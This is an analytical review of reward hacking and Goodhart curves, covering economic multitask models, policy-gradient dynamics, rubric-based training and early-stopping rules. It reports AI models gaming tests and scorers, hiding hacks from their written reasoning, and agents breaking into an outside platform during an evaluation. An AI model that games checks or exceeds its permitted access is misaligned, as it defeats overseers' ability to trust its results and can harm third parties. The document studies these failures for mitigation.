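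The harm from optimising a proxy depends heavily on how low the omitted feature can go. Let the true reward be 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), let x + y be at most 1, and let the proxy be x. The best split gives a true reward of 0.79. If y can't go below 0, optimising the proxy reduces this to 0.63. If y can fall to −4, the true reward ends at about −53, and if y can fall to −10, at about −22,000. In the budget example, neither feature can fall below zero, so the true reward ends at 1.00, still above its starting value.

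Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the attributes, and their squares can total at most 100. (The budget example is a two-attribute version, because effort there is the square of the feature it produces.) They write that the recommender meets the conditions of their second theorem, but it can't produce an unlimited loss. Negative attributes also have positive squares, so pushing one below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. Optimising the sum of revenue and engagement leaves diversity and well-being at zero, with a true reward of 14.1 out of a possible 20.

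### Remedies that the model allows

Any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true reward if the agent keeps every unmentioned attribute fixed and the proxy is the true reward with those attributes at their starting values. In the budget example, the agent would stop at 1.34. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to arrange when the list of unmentioned attributes is long and unknown.

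A designer can also change the proxy while the agent is optimising it. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the agent might destroy a great deal of some unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, the designer's best option is to switch the agent off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which gives up an unmentioned attribute only where the proxy gains from it. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true reward gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, small gains in the proxy also raise the true reward. The designer can keep updating which attributes the proxy contains and repeat this until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, as long as the agent moves slowly enough between updates. Switching the proxy to the second feature once the budget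 binds would raise the true reward from 1.34 to its maximum of 1.41.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If each proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. But the designer has to know the current sensitivity of every attribute, including those the proxy left out because they were hard to measure.

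The theorem about unlimited loss implies an eventual fall but does not imply an early rise. The result about sensitive attributes helps explain the rise, which can occur when a proxy starts with the attributes that matter most. An early rise can also come from spare resources, as in the budget example.

### The multitask model

Economists had already studied this competition between tasks in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills the tests measure.

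In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a private cost that depends on all the efforts together. The employer sees only noisy measures of some tasks and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to those measures. For two tasks, only one of them measured, and with no noise in the measurement, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

provided that the worker puts some effort into both. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ is how fast it rises with effort on the measured one. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, the best rate is 1 when the tasks don't interact. It drops to 0.5 when they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) and rises to 1.5 when work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5). With constant benefits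 and quadratic costs, the joint gain to employer and worker rises up to the best rate and falls beyond it. This is a Goodhart curve in which the size of the bonus is the optimisation pressure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus for finishing on time can be zero when a builder's unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential and the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's effort to speed and make the job worthless. With a fixed wage, the builder is content to divide the same hours as the client asks. A language model's reference policy is similar because it already produces some of the qualities that a reward leaves out.

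The idea reached AI research partly through the economics of incomplete contracts, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied to reward design. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite this economics literature but not the multitask model. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) groups their model and the multitask model together, as cases where a principal uses imperfect measures to design rewards for an agent.

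### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI directly. They start from five axioms:

1. Quality has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's resources are finite.
5. The number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools the agent can combine, because pairs of tools can interact.

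The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, each with diminishing returns to effort. If wᵢ is a quality's true weight and rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent gives it a weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, or (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation ignores it. Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation rather than the true goal drives behaviour.

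Their main proposition is that the agent puts no more effort into any unevaluated dimension than the best allocation does, that its allocation differs from the best one, and that its true reward is therefore lower. The last two claims hold only if every dimension is worth some effort. If the best allocation puts all effort into one evaluated dimension, the agent does the same and its true reward is no lower.

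Wang and Huang credit the underinvestment result to Holmstrom and Milgrom. The result compares the agent's effort with an ideal allocation rather than with its own earlier effort, so it doesn't produce a Goodhart curve. If the weights are fixed, an agent with a larger budget puts at least as much effort into each dimension as before, and the true reward rises. Wang and Huang only conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to degrade the evaluation itself, at which point more capability could do harm.

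One new contribution is a *distortion index*, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the true weight. Developers can calculate the gradient of a reward model, so in principle they could estimate the index before deployment. Wang and Huang state that an evaluated dimension gets too much effort exactly when its evaluation weight exceeds its true weight. The budget example contradicts this. With all weights equal to 1 and λ = ½, the index of the first feature is exactly 1, which should mean no distortion, but the agent gives it 0.8 of the effort instead of the ideal 0.5. The rule doesn't account for the effort that shifts to the first feature when the second feature's weight falls.

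Wang and Huang's other new contribution is a prediction that giving the same model more tools will lower quality on the dimensions nobody evaluates. They reason that if every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 quality dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would then cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang haven't tested this prediction, though researchers could do so directly.

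The arithmetic of coverage is correct, but the model doesn't support the claim that distortion keeps growing as coverage shrinks. With equal weights, square-root returns and λ = ½, the loss is 1.2% of the best possible reward when the evaluation covers 90% of dimensions, 5.7% when it covers one third and 0.5% when it covers 1%. An evaluation that covers almost no dimensions diverts almost no effort, so the agent's remaining concern for the true goal determines how it spends its effort. A failed test of the claim would therefore count against the claim but not against the model.

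### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The survey by Wang and colleagues gives a broader account, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, in which an evaluator is a lossy summary of the many features that people care about. The evaluator gives the same score to some behaviours that differ in true reward, as it might to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Optimisation then moves the policy towards whichever behaviour is easier to produce. Repeatedly training the policy and evaluator against each other may entrench the evaluator's failure to tell such behaviours apart.

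The hypothesis takes into account that effort is limited. When two behaviours get the same proxy reward, an agent has no reason to prefer the worse one, as the cautious proxy in the previous section showed. In the budget example, efforts of 0.8 and 0.2 get the same proxy reward as 0.8 and 0, so the second feature suffers only because the agent can spend its 0.2 on the first. Wang and colleagues also sort hacks by what the policy exploits: surface features, the reasoning behind an answer, the evaluator, or the environment that produces the score.

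It is weak as a scientific hypothesis. It defines no measure of compression and doesn't predict which feature will suffer first or where the true reward will peak. Almost any failure fits one of its three forces. One could test it by varying how much detail a reward keeps while holding the policy, data and training method fixed, but it doesn't predict how large the effect should be.

### A legal model that stopped answering

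In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. It did not depend on whether the model answered correctly, or answered at all.

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop. Among the roughly 35 responses that still had one, 66% were right, compared with 56% before training, but 35 answers are too few to establish that the model kept its legal ability. On the 84 held-out questions used to monitor training, accuracy among formatted answers fell from 54% to 20%, or one right answer out of five.

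Sahoo and Shenk explain the result with a proposition. If the model can write equally long, ornate text whether or not it commits to an answer, then never committing to one earns at least as much proxy reward as any policy with the same average surface features. But a policy that writes the same ornate text and then answers earns the same reward. Never answering earns more only than policies that sometimes give short, plain answers, so the proposition doesn't explain why the model stopped answering.

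The length limit is a better explanation. Responses could have at most 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in its second half, leaving little or no room for the answer. As in the budget example, the rewarded feature used up a shared resource that an unrewarded one needed.

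Sahoo and Shenk note that they can't separate this crowding out from a learned preference for not committing. Testing the trained model with a higher limit, or training it to answer first, would help to tell them apart. The timing also raises some doubt about crowding out. On the 84 held-out questions, accuracy was 50%, 44% and 33% after 15, 30 and 45 of the 476 training steps, so the decline began early, perhaps before most responses had reached the limit. Accuracy shows no initial rise at these checkpoints, so this is reward hacking but not Goodharting.

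### When features help each other, or nothing is scarce

Features can be complements in two senses, with opposite effects. They may be complements in *production*, so that work on one improves the other. Suppose half of any effort on the first feature in the budget example also counts towards the second. The true reward then rises from 0.99 to 1.67 as the agent uses up its spare effort, and to 1.71 as it moves the rest of its effort to the first feature. With a spillover of one fifth, the true reward still falls during that move, but only from 1.49 to 1.45. Wang and Huang write that such links weaken the distortion without eliminating it, but in this example a spillover of one half does eliminate it, because the best allocation also puts all the effort into the first feature.

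Features may instead be complements in *value*, meaning each is worth little without the other. If the true reward is the product of the two square roots, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and then falls to zero. Neglecting one feature then does much more damage than when the true reward is a sum.

Thorough background information in medical advice is of little use if the patient misses the instruction to call an ambulance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a *rubric*, a checklist whose items a judge model marks separately and then adds up. The model's score on rubric items of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria written by doctors and kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before training, naming one more item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key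 recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The researchers then kept the checklist's wording and changed only how it was scored. Giving credit for a group of items only if an answer met all of them raised the doctors' score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. This fits poorly with the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, at least if compression means having fewer separate scores. A single overall judgement did better than a sum of many, apparently because the model could no longer make up for missing an essential item by meeting easy, less important ones.

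A shortage of space in the answers doesn't explain the medical result. Halving the maximum response length made answers 42% shorter, but the doctors' score stayed at 27.1. Omissions from the reward also appeared to explain little of the result in this experiment. Adding explicit conditions for failure, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score by only 2.3 points, about as much as it varied between training runs. Under the same kind of additive reward, the quality of creative and other writing improved by 16.0 points, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

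Other experiments with rubrics find losses in neglected qualities. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had strong judge models compare a medical model before and after training. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% went to checking correctness or penalising faults. Judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model on 78% of prompts. Neglect would produce this pattern, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that even some qualities a rubric measures decline as the total score rises, because training favours qualities covered by more of the rubric's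 items.

True reward can fall without scarcity. The marking program that occasionally adds 100 points produces a Goodhart curve under best-of-n, even though no answer gives up quality to get the extra points. Mahmoud and colleagues' clearest rise and fall also came from mistaken scores. When a weak judge model marked answers against the rubric during training, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge and the same rubric, performance was still improving when training ended.

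## Which reward errors a learning policy finds

A reward can contain a disastrous error that training never reaches. Several of the theorems above prove that a harmful policy exists, in some cases very close to the starting policy, but a learner has to reach it one update at a time, from the outputs it samples. Steepest ascent in occupancy space omits this difficulty because it moves towards rare behaviour as readily as towards common behaviour.

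### How an output gains probability

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study *policy gradient*, the family of methods that developers mostly use to train language models on a reward. The simplest version of their model has one prompt and a finite list of outputs. Each output y has an adjustable number z(y), its *logit*, and the policy's probabilities are

π(y) = e^z(y) / Σ e^z(y′), summed over all outputs y′

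Training changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward V. Raising the logit of y by a small amount δ adds δ · π(y) · (1 − π(y)) to that output's probability and takes δ · π(y) · π(y′) from every other output y′. Adding up the rewards gained and lost gives a change in V of δ · π(y) · (r(y) − V), so

rate of change of z(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

The difference r(y) − V is the output's *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the logit, but only slowly if the output is rare.

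A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability, because other logits may rise faster. Shang and colleagues ran a case with five outputs, and the equation gives its first movements:

| Output | Starting probability | Reward | Rate of change of logit | Rate of change of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | −0.004 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.133 |
| Each of three bad ones | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.043 |

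Even with a perfectly accurate reward, training at first makes the best output less likely. Under the natural gradient described earlier, each logit instead changes at a rate equal to the advantage alone, so the best output always becomes more likely relative to the mediocre one.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this equation to sort reward errors by their effect on training. An error is usually *benign* if the proxy scores the output below the policy's starting average. The output's advantage then starts negative and stays negative because the average proxy reward only rises. If the average is 0.6, it hardly matters whether a bad answer scores 0.1 or 0.5. The exception is an output that deserved the top score, because training would then suppress the answer the designers want. They also count errors on very improbable outputs as benign, but those errors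 stay benign only for a limited time.

The best-known harmful error gives a bad output a higher proxy reward than the best output. A common bad output with a middling proxy reward can also do harm by gaining probability that would otherwise go to the best output. This delays the rise in true reward but doesn't eventually make it fall.

An error is *beneficial* if it prevents such a delay. In the five-output case, training on the true reward concentrates the policy on the mediocre output. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best output hardly ever appears, and learning nearly stops. If the proxy instead scores the mediocre output at −1, like the bad ones, probability moves directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues saw this with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from samples.

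The time saved by training with the erroneous reward instead of the accurate one provably grows without limit as the best output's starting probability p shrinks. Reaching a near-optimal true reward takes at least the order of p^(−14/13) with the accurate reward, and at most the order of 1/p with the erroneous one. However, the guaranteed ratio between these times grows very slowly, increasing tenfold only when p becomes ten trillion times smaller.

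The benefit of the erroneous reward also comes late. In the five-output case, training with it initially lowers the true reward at a rate of 0.0085, because the mediocre output becomes less likely before the best one is common. Training with the accurate reward initially raises the true reward at a rate of 0.23, so the accurate reward is the better choice for a short run.

Shang and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to obey two extra instructions in every answer. One reward gave half a point for each instruction obeyed, and the other gave a point only for obeying both. When the model already obeyed one instruction much more often than the other, half-points could leave it obeying only the easier one, though it learned some of these unequal pairs quickly. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both instructions in about half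 of the runs and neither in the rest, because it had to obey both by chance before it received any reward.

Such exceptions may occur partly because raising the logit of one answer in a neural network also raises the logits of similar answers. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best and mediocre outputs are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre one may be necessary to reach the best one. If the two are dissimilar, meaning that raising the logit of one lowers that of the other, the policy may never reach the best output.

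### Why a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used a further reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted gains in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but every version of the measure had a rank correlation below 0.4 with those gains, and some correlations were negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not reliably improve the measure.

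The results for one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, suggest why no such measure can do very well. It ranked 82.8% of comparisons correctly, a higher share than seven of the other twelve models.

| Language model trained on it | Change in true reward | Place among the 13 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | first |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | last |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | last |
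| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | last |

The other twelve reward models improved all four language models. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the worst result, since internlm2 scored 0.850 for that language model, higher than four other reward models. A separate GPT judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time, so the fall was not specific to the model that stood in for the true reward. One policy could evidently find the reward model's errors easily while another could not, so a test of the reward model alone could not have predicted both results.

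### Rare errors in long training runs

The claim that errors on improbable outputs are benign rests on a theorem with a time limit. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a certain set of outputs, by at most Δ. Training on either reward for a time T then gives nearly the same policy, with no event's probability differing by more than ε, provided that the set's starting probability is at most

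2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

B is the largest size of any output's features, which is 1 in the simple model. For ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the set's initial probability must be below about 1 in 110,000 if T is 1, and below 4 × 10⁻²³ if T is 5. This limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for long runs.

A case with two outputs shows what can happen after the guarantee lapses. An honest answer earns 0.8 under both rewards. An exploit has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and starts with a probability of one in a thousand. Writing p for the exploit's probability, the logit equation gives

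rate of change of p = 0.4 · p² · (1 − p)²

| Exploit's share of outputs | True reward | Time, policy gradient | Time, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.799 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.792 | 2,262 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 2,499 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 2,532 | 35 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 2,565 | 46 |

With ε = 0.1, the theorem covers this policy only up to time 0.53, although the exploit stays below 10% for thousands of times longer. The theorem is therefore very conservative, but no version of it could hold forever, because the exploit eventually takes over. The honest answer delays the exploit just as a mediocre answer delays a better one, and the policy looks safe for most of the run. Then nearly all of the loss occurs within 66 units of time. The natural gradient delays the exploit much less.

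In experiments with code-writing models, too, some models that rarely hacked before training quickly came to hack more often. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs with two small models and two known loopholes. It defines the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploit a loophole. Models with a higher hacking rate before training did not always reach the onset sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all shifted the onset, which also varied between repeats of the same run.

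The onset came earlier when the policy made more attempts per problem. One likely reason is that more attempts are more likely to include a rare exploit. If an exploit has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in each attempt, it has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 6.2% chance in 64.

The onset is still fairly predictable for someone who knows how training unfolds. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the larger model's median onset under new training conditions. The prediction had a relative error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs under those conditions. The simulator has been useful only for loopholes that its designers could already detect, on problems from the same pool. The onset also depends on the kind of scoring error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward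 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that planting different biases in a judge's scores led to widely different onsets, and links the differences to how closely each bias was entangled with the task.

### Capability and sudden changes

The idea that stronger learners find more errors comes from an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one consideration with another, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. They varied the size of the policy network and checked whether larger networks earned less true reward.

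| Task | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short average commute. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks beyond a certain size instead blocked the ramp, an exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues also saw. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a *phase transition* and warn that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller networks.

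The true reward can drop suddenly even when ability improves gradually. Suppose merging earns a proxy reward of 0.8, and the proxy reward for blocking the ramp rises smoothly with skill from 0.7 to 0.9. When the reward for blocking passes 0.8, the best policy for the proxy switches completely from merging to blocking, and the true reward drops all at once.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other capabilities, each in a single task. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, which is the Goodhart curve. Larger networks trained on the same proxy had shown no such fall. Finer control of the cars and more infection testing in the pandemic task lowered the true reward, but these two results are weaker evidence about optimisation pressure because the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the other Riverraid task, larger networks survived longer while shooting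 less, which the proxy rewarded, and their true score improved.

Later studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more. Wang and colleagues write that the risk scales directly with capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a hacking rate of 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter one, both trained on the same flawed tests. But *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests and found it smaller in stronger models, though never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in hacking over time and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

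These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments hold different things fixed. Pan and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues both trained every model on the flawed reward, whereas the benchmarks tested finished models with different training histories. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer any effect of scale from hacking rates across models.

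A stronger model is better at finding exploits but gains less reward from them. If honest attempts pass 20% of the time, an exploit that always passes has an advantage of about 0.8. If honest attempts pass 95% of the time, the advantage is only 0.05, and training reinforces the exploit much more slowly. On this account, the danger is greatest for tasks that a model can cheat on but can't yet do. A stronger model still faces this danger, but on harder tasks.

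### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimise a proxy without changing a model's weights. Best-of-n selects among finished outputs, and automatic *prompt optimisation* rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps whichever version scores best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares all three in an exact example with five outputs:

| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
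|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Proxy B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The average true reward starts at 0.31. Idealised training with a KL penalty represents weight updates, and a family of policies with one adjustable number represents prompts.

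| Method | Proxy A, highest true reward | Proxy A, at strongest setting | Proxy B, at strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n, up to n = 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompts | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Proxy A barely harms the restricted family because the family can't concentrate on the rarest output. That limit doesn't protect it from proxy B, whose error is in the outputs the model already produces most often. How the methods rank therefore depends on where the error is. Real prompts may not behave like this family, since a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour more than a long one, so capping the length of edits can't replace limiting KL divergence.

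*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes prompt optimisers that ran for months on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. One prompt change raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, and precision in identifying defects did not improve. This is reward hacking, but there is no evidence that true reward fell. The figures come from single runs on small test suites. None of the suites Wahi lists is the right size to produce both percentages, so they were probably measured on different sets of items.

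Two other incidents did more damage. A mistake in the data had reversed some human reviewers' decisions, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to match the reversed decisions. Another optimiser replaced a judge's entire marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for each, and the average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92. In both incidents, a single edit changed every later output at once, with no gradual drift leading up to the failure.

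Few studies have directly compared prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, applied both methods to three tasks with flawed rewards, including one that rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. Prompt optimisation generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward, and reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many model calls to converge. But the prompt optimiser in those runs had instructions to look for hacks, so the result shows that prompts can carry an exploit but doesn't show how readily an ordinary optimiser would find one. The prompts described the exploits in plain words, and the true reward rose again after the researchers had those passages removed.

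Reinforcement learning did better at finding exploits in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), where models searched simulated institutions for loopholes. Best-of-n rediscovered 54% of the loopholes that real institutions later closed, and reinforcement learning rediscovered more. Evolving the prompt produced loopholes that looked more severe but were often implausible. The tasks, budgets and feedback differ too much between these studies to support a general ranking of the three methods.

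### Agents that reason about how they are scored

A policy needs nothing like a plan to learn behaviour that is rewarded by mistake. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case OpenAI had made public, in which a reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it mentioned them more often, their outputs were used to train new models, and several models came to mention them excessively. The logit equation describes this kind of drift well. Outputs with goblins had a positive advantage, so they became more common, which made their logits rise faster.

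*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes coding agents from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting flaws in a task's scoring or set-up. When asked, the agents disavowed such strategies and showed they knew users would not want them. Telling an agent what the designers want may not help either. In one test that MIRI cites, the hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the agent was asked to use only the methods the designer had probably intended.

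In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After investigating, METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Deng and colleagues cite the incident as a reason not to assume that developers can close every loophole in advance.

Beigi and colleagues followed the change from drift to reasoning during training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the true reward. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. At each stage, they asked the model to assess the same set of solutions. It first became better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests,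 and then at explaining how a wrong solution could pass. All three abilities rose before hacking became frequent, and they predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. Suppressing the corresponding patterns in the network's activity reduced hacking, so the abilities seem to contribute to it.

The boundary between the two processes is not sharp. In one sequence that Beigi and colleagues print, the model used an exploit before it understood that it was one. It believed the exploit was a correct solution at step 40, was unsure at step 80, and acknowledged at step 140 that it did not solve the problem. An agent that can recognise cheating when asked also may not have thought about cheating while it worked. Its written reasoning may not show whether it did, since Biddulph and Carroll found that models trained by reinforcement learning often hacked simple tasks without mentioning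 it.

Some of the earlier explanations also apply to agents that reason. Selection for high scores still favours overrated attempts, whether chance or planning produced them. Effort an agent puts into satisfying a test can't go into the untested parts of the task. The logit equation still governs how quickly training reinforces a successful exploit.

Arguments that rely on an exploit being rare carry over least well from blind sampling to agents that can work out what the tests omit. Blind sampling might need millions of attempts to hit a particular flaw, but such an agent can construct an exploit on its first attempt, so the exploit's frequency in earlier outputs is a poor predictor of how soon it will appear. It is also unsafe to assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, because an agent has most reason to look for an error when it can't do the task honestly.

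None of these mechanisms explains why METR's agents hacked during a test. The scores did not update their weights, so the hacking must have come from habits they had acquired elsewhere. Reinforcement learning may be one source. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Comparing one pair of models can't show which part of the extra training made the difference, or why a habit learned on some flawed rewards should extend to others.

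## What the explanations have been used for

An explanation of the Goodhart curve can help a designer decide when to stop training, what to penalise and what to measure. Harm-aware accuracy, which ignores ranking errors that training is unlikely to act on, came from one such explanation. Karwowski and colleagues drew three methods from their geometric account: a rule for stopping early, an objective that guards against the worst plausible true reward, and an iterative method for obtaining a better proxy when optimising the current one is no longer guaranteed to improve the true reward.

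### When to stop

The designer has to specify an upper limit θ on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward. Let α be the angle between the direction of a training step and the proxy's direction. If α is at most 90° − θ, the true return can't fall on that step. If α is larger, the return falls for at least one possible true reward within the limit.

The designer can check this without knowing the true reward, because the proxy return rises by the proxy's size times cos α for each unit of distance. Training should stop before the first step on which

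(proxy gain / distance moved in occupancy) / size of the proxy < sin θ

Here the proxy's size is the length of its reward vector after projection. (This is the inequality in the paper's corollary. The published pseudocode has it the wrong way round and would stop before the first step.)

In the three-action example, the proxy rewards are (3, 2, −5) and the true rewards are (1, 3, −4). The proxy's size is √38, or 6.16, and the angle between the proxy and true rewards is 22.7°, so the threshold is 0.386. On the first leg, the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction, so the left-hand side is 1. On the second leg, it moves 0.467 of its probability from B to A, which gains 0.467 in proxy return over a distance of 0.66. That is 0.707 per unit of distance, and dividing by 6.16 gives 0.115, which is below the threshold. Training therefore stops when the probability of C reaches zero, with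 a true return of 1.93, before the true return can fall to 1.

The rule also works well in the four-action example, where the three legs score 1, 0.475 and 0.090 against a threshold of 0.297. Training stops after the second leg, where the true return peaks at 2.89. But this assumes that the designer knows the angle is 17°. A designer who knew only that it was below 30° would use a threshold of 0.5 and stop after the first leg, with a true return of 2.13 and a policy that still picks C 21% of the time.

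### What stopping early costs

Even a designer who knows the exact angle can stop too soon. If the true rewards in the three-action example were (3, 1, −4), the angle would be 9.5° and the threshold 0.165. Training would again stop when the probability of C reached zero, at a true return of 2.07, although the last leg would have raised it to 3. The rule would allow that leg only if the designer knew that the angle was below 6.6°. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Just past the stopping point, the return is still rising under most of the candidate true rewards, and the rule gives up those gains to protect against the few under which it isn't.

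They tested the rule on the same artificial environments in which 19.3% of runs had shown a fall. Exact steepest ascent was too expensive to compute, so they used the two procedures from those experiments, maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality, as approximations. The rule prevented every fall. It also lost a good deal of true reward compared with training to the end. The figures for maximal causal entropy are typical:

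| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Other grids | 29% | 21% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The results varied widely within each row. In some runs stopping early lost all of the available reward, and in others it gained more than 60%. Most runs had no fall to avoid, so stopping early could only reduce their reward. Among the runs that did have a fall, a line fitted to the results gives an average loss of 39% when the fall was tiny, with the loss shrinking to zero only when the fall was about 21% of the possible range. Since small falls were much more common than large ones, stopping early usually lost more reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall matters more than good average performance.

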